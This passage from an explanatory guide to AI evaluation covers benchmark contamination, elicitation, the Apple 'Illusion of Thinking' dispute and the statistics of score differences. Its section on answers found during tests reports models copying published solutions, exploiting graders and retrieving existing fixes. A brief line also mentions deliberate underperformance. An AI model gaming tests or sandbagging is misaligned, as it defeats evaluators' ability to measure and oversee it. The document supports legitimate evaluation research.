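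It takes less work to compare existing items from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, but the newer items may be harder. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and only 17.3 per cent of 110 repair tasks created after its release. Some of that gap of almost 30 points may come from difficulty rather than memory. To check, an evaluator can run a model that predates both sets, as Zhang and colleagues did, and see whether it shows a similar gap. She also needs to know the cutoff, which some developers do not publish.

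Changing the surface details of a task avoids most of this problem because the underlying task stays the same. Chen and colleagues reworded the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote the code near each fault, without changing what the programs did. Three models' scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, which they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, fell by 14.4 points. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the descriptions made little or no difference.

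To check that the changes had not just made the tasks harder, they applied them to the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score did not change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model solved only 19 of those tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The points lost on SWE-bench Verified may also reflect general familiarity with the projects more than memorised fixes. A programmer who had used Django for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. That familiarity is useful for work on Django, though it would not help with a company's private code.

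A score that holds up when the tasks are reworded is not evidence that the model never saw the answers. In Singh's experiment, exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks, almost as much as on the original ones.

Another approach is to remove suspicious tasks and recalculate the scores, as Anthropic did for SWE-bench. A version of Claude compared each model's solutions with the original fixes, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the models appeared to have used memory. At its main setting, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead had been about 13 points.

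This is evidence against memorisation explaining most of the recent progress on the benchmark, though it comes from a company with an interest in the result. The comparison would also miss a fix that the model remembered in outline and wrote in its own way. Anthropic says the pattern of scores is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers another coding benchmark, reports little similarity between models' solutions and the reference solutions, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination.

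### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. Evaluators can catch this by reading the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a transcript as a log of the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool use and the results.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved an exercise by using a solution published online, one such case for o3, and none for the nine other models. NIST also cites a case with a larger effect, in which blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15 per cent.

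Transcripts are long, and a small sample can miss rare cheating. If an agent looks up the answer in 2 per cent of its runs, an evaluator who reads 30 transcripts has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no cases. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search all the logs. Transcripts can also reveal attempts to exploit the grader. Evaluators can also measure these attempts by giving agents tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass is a sign of cheating. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did this and found that some leading models cheated on most of the tasks.

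AISI found that every leading model it examined in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat unprompted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These rates cover attempts, so they don't show how much cheating inflated the scores. The Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers found that more capable models generally cheated more, while AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models.

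Evaluators can also try to prevent models from looking up answers during a test. When the Center for AI Safety began testing models on SWE-bench Pro, it found that agents could find existing fixes in a project's stored history or by downloading the repaired version. It changed the tasks to show agents only the faulty version, without any later history, and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. It warned that other copies of the benchmark might still have these weaknesses, and that more powerful models might find ways around its changes. Scores from the original and patched versions are not comparable. An evaluator who runs the same model on both can estimate how many points came from looking up answers.

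Whether a search counts as cheating depends partly on the claim being tested. If the claim is about an agent with internet access, the agent should be allowed to read documentation online, as programmers do. But an agent that downloads the finished fix has not shown that it could fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

### Keeping the answers out of training

Benchmark makers can make contamination less likely by putting test files behind a password so that programs collecting web pages for training cannot read them. They can also add a canary string, which is distinctive marker text that developers can search for to filter the files out of their training data. OpenAI recommends both. A canary string works only if developers look for it and every copy of the test includes it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks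 to other websites and forums, and even restricted ones can reach training data indirectly. Anthropic filtered CharXiv's images out of its training data but still found most of the questions and answers there as text.

Held-out sets give stronger protection because the developer never receives the answers. Epoch, for example, planned to hold out 50 FrontierMath problems. Running the questions on a closed model still reveals them to its developer, so Zhang and colleagues kept back a few extra GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked.

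NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, is a government-run version of this. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models, which NIST tests on the data in a closed environment. The *AITE Overview* lists three tests, with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. NIST publishes every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model.

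AITE is still small. According to the road map from NIST (2026), it started with results from a single model and will accept only a few more tests and models in its first phase. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on other tasks. AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. For now, the programme cannot settle a dispute about mathematics or software repair, but it could become a template for tests that can.

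### The cost of secrecy

When a test is hidden from developers, outsiders can't inspect it for faults either. Critics could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because its makers had published them, but outsiders had to wait for Epoch to announce the errors in FrontierMath's mostly private problems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that private benchmarks give too much authority to the organisations that run them, since only they can check the questions, the scoring and any bias in the selection.

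One proposed compromise is to keep the test secret while it is in use and make it public later. Before testing, its makers publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Afterwards they reveal a random selection, and anyone can compute the hash again to confirm that these are the original items. The makers also replace some of the questions in each round.

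The hash proves only that nobody changed the items, so how well reviewers can check their quality depends on how many the makers release. If the makers released 50 random items from a set of 500 in which 30 per cent were broken, reviewers would see about 15 broken ones, enough to expose the problem. But those 50 items could no longer count towards new scores, and replacing them takes work. For example, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 school mathematics problems and kept only 1,205 after checking their quality and matching them to GSM8K.

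## Getting the model's best performance before saying it cannot

Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while a poor prompt or harness makes it look less capable. The second error matters most when an evaluator wants to say that a model cannot do something, since she first has to rule out the other reasons it might have failed.

| Possible cause | Signs of it | What the evaluator can do |
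|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | The model misreads the task or answers in the wrong format | Reword the task |
| Missing tools | The method is right, but the model slips in a long calculation | Let it run code, if the claim allows tools |
| Output limit | The answer breaks off, or the model says a full answer would be too long | Work out how long a correct answer has to be |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Count refusals separately, or test a version without refusals |
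| Too small a budget | Some attempts come close | Raise the reasoning effort and the number of attempts |
| Faulty hosting | Scores are far below published ones | Try another host |

A model may also underperform on purpose, and ordinary testing may not reveal it.

A score of zero looks the same whatever the cause, so the evaluator has to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs. Including a very easy version of the task also helps, because if the model fails that too, the harness is probably broken.

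### Elicitation step by step

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as an experiment. It covers automated tests of models rather than agents, though many of its practices apply to both. Suppose an evaluator has 100 programs to repair, and the model does badly with her first prompt. Following the guide, she would work roughly like this:

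1. She divides the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. The guide suggests two to five tasks for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation. She might use 4, 72 and 24.
2. She tries the exploratory tasks by hand and reads what the model does.
3. She tries different prompts, reasoning settings and other changes on the tuning set.
4. She logs what she changed, why, and how it affected the results, including the settings she discarded.
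5. She stops according to a rule she wrote down at the start.
6. She runs the final settings on the evaluation set, which she has not looked at until now, and reports that score.

An evaluator can include a stopping rule for elicitation in the plan she preregisters, since the guide's advice doesn't provide one. For example, she might stop when five changes in a row have failed to raise the tuning score by two points, or after 40 hours of work. Without a rule, a critic who expects the model to fail can give up early, and a developer can keep going until the score looks good.

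The guide describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 20 questions, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right whichever prompt she uses. The best of the 20 prompts will still score about 70 per cent on average. If she reports that score, she overstates the model's ability by about 20 points, because the same prompt would score about 50 per cent on new questions.

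Testing on held-out questions does not catch every kind of overfitting. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for weaker ones. On BigToM, a benchmark about what characters in stories believe, the best harnesses answered the questions by reducing them to rules. Those rules would work just as well on held-out BigToM questions, because all the questions have the same structure. An evaluator would need questions from another source to find out whether the model had become better at reasoning about beliefs.

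Overfitting matters less when rebutting a claim that a model cannot do something, since one verified success is enough, even if it took a hundred prompts. The evaluator needs a held-out score only to estimate how often the model succeeds.

When comparing models, the evaluator should score all answers in the same way, but she doesn't always have to use the same prompt. According to the network's guide, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do, so if she is comparing their best performance, she should let each model have its own prompt. To keep the comparison fair, she should spend about the same effort on each.

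### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that AI models cannot reason. The researchers tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. Most of the dispute over the study concerned two of these puzzles.

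In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg provides temporary storage. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

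The models had to write out every move and could not run code. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and a program checked the moves. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason less, though they had tokens left. Accuracy did not improve when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle.

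Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities" and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. Ruben Hassid, the creator of an AI writing tool, went further and said Apple had proved that such models "don't actually reason at all", according to VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the failures mostly came from the design of the tests. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But even if Lawsen meant it as a joke, anyone can check its main objections.

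### Did the models run out of space?

To move *n* disks, a player has to move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves, M, therefore roughly doubles with each added disk:

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The table shows how long the answers would be, and how often a hypothetical model would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time.

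| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Lawsen's objection is right for 13 or more disks. An answer for 15 disks would need five times as many tokens as the models had, so a model's failure to write one shows nothing about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 disks from their paper.

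The token limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, where a full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain them by estimating that the models would use up their 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. That estimate assumed that the models had to repeat the list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that they did not, and Lawsen withdrew the estimate. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), published four months later, still repeats it.

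Lawsen's corrected reply argues instead that the models chose to stop early. Some evidence for this comes from Lawrence Chan of METR, who repeated part of the experiment. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025) reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. Stopping early would also explain why the models reasoned less on bigger puzzles. But it doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

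Small mistakes can also add up to a collapse. If *p* is the chance of getting one move right, and mistakes are independent, the chance P of solving the whole puzzle is

P(n) = p × P(n − 1)²

because the player has to move the smaller stack twice. In the table, a model that makes one mistake in 100 moves goes from solving most six-disk puzzles to solving almost no nine-disk ones, without getting any worse at a single move.

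This is probably only part of the explanation. A first mistake after about 40 moves suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5 per cent per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so it must have made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, with failures starting at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth without progress. The results are rough, with only ten trials at each size, but they are good evidence that output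 limits were not the main cause of failure at eight disks.

### Puzzles that had no solution

Lawsen's other main objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that they used a boat for three in all the larger puzzles, so they apparently marked models as failing when they didn't solve puzzles that have no solution. A commenter on Chan's post noticed that an appendix may have implied a larger boat. The revised paper leaves out these puzzles but does not say what size boat the researchers had used.

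They defend their conclusion by noting that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. That is a fair reply about the models they tested, but when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So larger River Crossing puzzles are not always harder, and a model that fails at one size may still succeed at a larger one.

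Chan also found that models did much better with three pairs when the prompt used a more familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals". The models sometimes gave the right answer even when their reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that the new wording improved the score partly by helping them recall a solution.

Tools made a clear difference when three Pfizer researchers tested o4-mini on river-crossing puzzles (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025, *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*). Without tools, the model failed a puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and it declared some solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle by searching through the possible moves. It also solved one with 20 pairs and a boat for four, though GPT-4o failed that puzzle with the same tool.

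These results also weaken Lawsen's argument that models scored zero for correctly answering that a puzzle had no solution. A model that also labels solvable puzzles impossible may be giving that answer when it fails to find a solution.

### Which objections hold

Lawsen's two main objections are valid undercutting challenges, but only to the results for the largest puzzles. They don't affect the narrower finding that several leading models of early 2025 usually failed at around eight disks when they had to write out the moves without tools.

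Lawsen's experiment does not rebut that finding. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, reports "very high accuracy" without giving figures, and admits running too few trials. Writing a well-known program is also a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves one by one. Someone who knows how to do long division might still make a mistake when dividing a 50-digit number.

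But the same difference undermines the broad conclusion that the models cannot reason. Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for a test of unaided work, but the result then applies only to unaided work. A student who cannot finish a very long calculation without an error may still understand the mathematics. Chan makes a similar point, admitting that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

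### The same puzzles with better procedures

Later researchers got much further without changing the models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses a separate model call for each move and takes a vote among several answers. It completed the 20-disk task, which requires more than a million moves, without a mistake.

Voting works well when errors are rare and independent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that o4-mini got individual Tower of Hanoi moves wrong at most 8 per cent of the time on puzzles of up to 12 disks. If each of 15 independent attempts at a move has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about six in a million.

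On the checkers puzzle, voting was not enough. On a few hard steps, the models made the same mistake more than half the time, so more votes could not correct it. Many of these mistakes were copying errors. When writing out the board after a move, o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that they are not inherently hard.

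The paper's own procedure, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and combines the predictions by voting. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle with each procedure over 50 runs.

| Procedure | 11 checkers per side | 12 checkers per side |
|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% |
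| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers per side, which take 323 moves. It ran at a low reasoning setting and had no tools.

To achieve these gains, LEAD used about 12 times as many tokens on the 11-checker puzzle as the method of making one move per call. The prompts also explained how to solve the puzzle, so the results show that the models can carry out a long plan but don't show that they can devise one. Still, the results are strong evidence against a fundamental barrier at the puzzle sizes where the original models failed.

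*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but it used models from 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had already tested. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how those models would do on the original test.

### How much elicitation can change a score

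Outside these puzzles, stronger setups also produced large gains for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and for o3-mini on FrontierMath. A critic who had tested only the weaker setups would have greatly underestimated both models.

A higher score may come partly from extra computing rather than a better method. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several harnesses for OpenAI's coding agent Codex on ARC-AGI-3. One harness, which asks the agent to stop and report any difficulty before continuing, raised both the score and the cost without changing the model or its reasoning setting. Harnesses with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra computing may have caused the improvement, or better agents may have cost more because they reached more levels. An evaluator can separate these explanations by giving each harness the same budget.

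The same harness may not help every model equally. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, custom harnesses helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already stronger. Comparing the two models without harnesses would have made the gap between them look larger.

Many published evaluations don't give readers enough information to judge whether the evaluators did enough to get the model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they checked, only 21.2 per cent disclose whether reasoning was switched on.

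The models tested were also well behind the best available at the time. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure may be too high, because the researchers had to estimate when most of the tests took place. For the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how the effects of an older model, no tools, a simple harness and other weaknesses could combine to leave only 12 per cent of the best available performance. The figure is illustrative rather than measured. It assumes that the effects are independent, and some of the comparisons behind it changed the model as well as the setting. They did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they cannot say how many of the reported failures would disappear with better elicitation.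 A paper reporting that a small model without tools failed at diagnosis may be correct about that model, but its title should not make a claim about AI in general.

### What repeated failure can establish

Suppose an evaluator has done all this and the model still fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the failures at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

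(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even when one of Apple's models got all 25 answers wrong at a given puzzle size, it might have been able to solve up to 11 per cent of puzzles that size. After 20 failures, a success rate of 14 per cent is still possible, and a model with that rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in five more attempts. Twenty failures are therefore far too few to support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to rule out even a 1 per cent success rate.

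The evaluator also has to say whether she repeated one task or tried different ones. If she tried one task 100 times, the limit of 3 per cent applies to that task. If she tried 100 different tasks once each, it applies to the average over tasks of that kind, and the model might solve 3 per cent of those tasks every time.

With one move per call, o4-mini failed all 50 runs of the 12-checker puzzle, which rules out success rates above about 6 per cent, but only for that procedure. With LEAD, another procedure, the same model solved the puzzle 56 per cent of the time.

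More attempts do not help if they all fail for the same reason. If a harness cuts every answer off halfway, 1,000 failures provide no more evidence of inability than one. After 100 failures, an evaluator will usually learn more by changing the prompt, the tools or the harness than by running the same test again. She can also ask another team to try, since they may think of something she did not.

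Results on easier versions of the task help too. If a model solves nearly all the small cases, some of the medium ones and none of the large ones, and better prompts and harnesses have stopped raising its scores, the failures on the large cases probably reflect a real limit under the conditions tested.

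## Judging whether a difference in scores is real

Luck can also mislead an evaluator when a model succeeds most of the time. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Before arguing about what this means for software engineering, evaluators should check whether chance could produce a six-point gap on 500 tasks.

### The margin of error

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a typical task and attempts *n* unrelated tasks, its score will differ from *p* by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

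SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score of 80 per cent on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, giving 80 ± 3.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

When two models have separate scores, the errors combine:

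SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For scores of 74.9 and 80.9 on 500 tasks, the standard errors are 1.9 and 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is 2.6. The 95 per cent interval for the gain is therefore 6 ± 5.1 points, or 0.9 to 11.1. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is statistically significant by the usual convention, but the true gain could be trivial or very large.

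These intervals are approximate because neither score can come from a single run of 500 tasks, which would give a multiple of 0.2 points. Averaging several runs would make the errors smaller, and leaving out some tasks would make them larger.

Two models may differ in ability even when the gap between their scores is not statistically significant. If they score 78% and 81% on 500 tasks, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 points. A critic can fairly say that this result does not establish the second model's lead, but would need a much narrower interval to say that there is no lead.

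The simple formula fails for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100 per cent. If GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the formula would give an upper limit of 102 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this and gives a range of 87 to 99.6 per cent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this and other methods.

### Comparing two models task by task

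Totals leave out useful information when both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose the newer model solved 58 tasks that the older one missed, and missed 28 that the older one solved. The other 414 tasks, on which they agree, say nothing about which is better. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of disagreements, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With counts of 58 and 28, the standard error is 1.8 points instead of 2.6, and the interval for the gain narrows to between 2.4 and 9.6 points. The method works because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so much of the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains affects both models equally.

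Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the task-by-task difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A reader who sees only two total scores near 80 per cent on the same 500 tasks can therefore guess that a gap of less than about 3.5 points would not be statistically significant, even if the task-by-task results were available.

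Evaluators can reduce the error further by running each model several times and averaging its score on each task. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that score around 50 per cent must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator compares total scores. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

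All of this requires each model's result on each task, which developers often don't publish. A challenger who doubts a small lead should ask for those results before paying for a rerun.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The formulas above assume that the tasks are unrelated. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get many questions wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage to calculate the standard error for an Anthropic model, the result was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

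Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when problems share templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of a school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on them. The scores typically varied by 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates.

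A standard formula from survey research predicts how much grouping enlarges the error:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of items per group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). In Qiu's data ρ was 0.74, so by this formula, using ten versions per template multiplies the error by about 2.8 and makes the 100 problems only as informative as about 13 unrelated ones. The error actually grew about 3.5-fold, partly because drawing 100 different templates used up much of a limited supply, which made those scores unusually stable.

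SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Results within a project are only weakly correlated, with a typical ρ of 0.034. But with about 42 tasks per project, even this correlation would increase the margin of error by roughly half if an evaluator wanted to generalise to other projects. A score of 80 per cent would then have a margin of at least 5 points rather than 3.5.

### How many tasks a test needs

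An evaluator can work out in advance how many tasks she needs to detect a gap of a given size. She usually accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, of finding a real gap. The number of unrelated tasks is then

n = 7.85 × V/d²

where *d* is the gap and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single task. The number 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks. For two models that score around 80 per cent, *V* is about 0.32 if she compares totals, and about 0.16 by Wang's rule if she compares task by task.

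| Gap to detect | Tasks needed, comparing totals | Tasks needed, comparing task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 130 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 12,600 |

Detecting a two-point gap in scores takes about 3,100 tasks, six times the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks, even a careful comparison would miss a real five-point gap one time in five.

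Repeated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further attempts help less and less, because they don't reduce the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

Adding more tasks does not correct an error that affects all of them. When an AI model grades the answers, the score depends on which model grades and how its instructions are worded. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications, so the correct standard errors were two to three times as large. Adding data made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals became narrower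 without becoming more accurate.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Suppose a model always solves the same 400 of 500 tasks and always fails the other 100. Its score on this benchmark is 80 per cent, with no margin of error. But on 500 new tasks of the same kind, the model might well score 77 or 83 per cent.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, so its only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently on different runs. Generalized accuracy covers all the questions that could have been in the benchmark, so its interval also has to allow for the choice of questions. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), suits generalized accuracy but gives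 an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

The report, published in February 2026, also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the method gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the chance of a right answer. An AI model with an ability of 2 would get a question of difficulty 0 right 88 per cent of the time, and one of difficulty 3 right 27 per cent of the time. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed quantities to estimate and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions.

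Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, on a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on this benchmark but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a critic can accept a developer's claim that its model did better on GPQA-Diamond and still point out that this doesn't establish that the model is better at questions of that kind.

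The method also shows where the variation in scores comes from. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on the same question when judging whether arguments were logically valid. More attempts at each question would therefore help pin down the score on the logic task, while the table task needs more questions. The report used the third benchmark, Global-MMLU Lite, for similar comparisons between languages.

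On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so solving the items marked "hard" does not by itself show that a model is highly capable.

Mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but it is hard to check that the benchmark resembles a random sample from the wider population of questions. Few benchmark makers choose their questions at random.

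### Picking the best of many

A correctly calculated confidence interval for one score can still mislead if the developer chose that score from many. Suppose a developer has several variants of a model, each with an 80 per cent chance of solving any task. The developer tests each variant once on 500 tasks and announces the best result.

| Variants tested | Expected best score | Chance that at least one scores above 83.5 |
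|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 81.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 82.8 | 22% |
| 20 | 83.3 | 40% |
| 50 | 84.0 | 72% |

With 50 equally good variants, the developer would on average announce a gain of four points. On a real benchmark the gain would usually be smaller, because a model passes some tasks on every run and fails others on every run, which makes its score vary less. As with the choice of a prompt, the developer should report the best-scoring variant's score on fresh tasks, or at least say how many variants there were.

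Leaderboards create a similar problem because readers compare many models at once. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, nearly two pairs on average would still look different by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant on their own by the usual formula, but not after a correction for the 36 comparisons. One of them was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so a question-by-question comparison might confirm some of these gaps.

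### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the best-known AI leaderboard of allowing this kind of selection. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a lead of *d* points means that a model should win a share of

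1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4 per cent of the time, and a lead of 50 points means 57 per cent.

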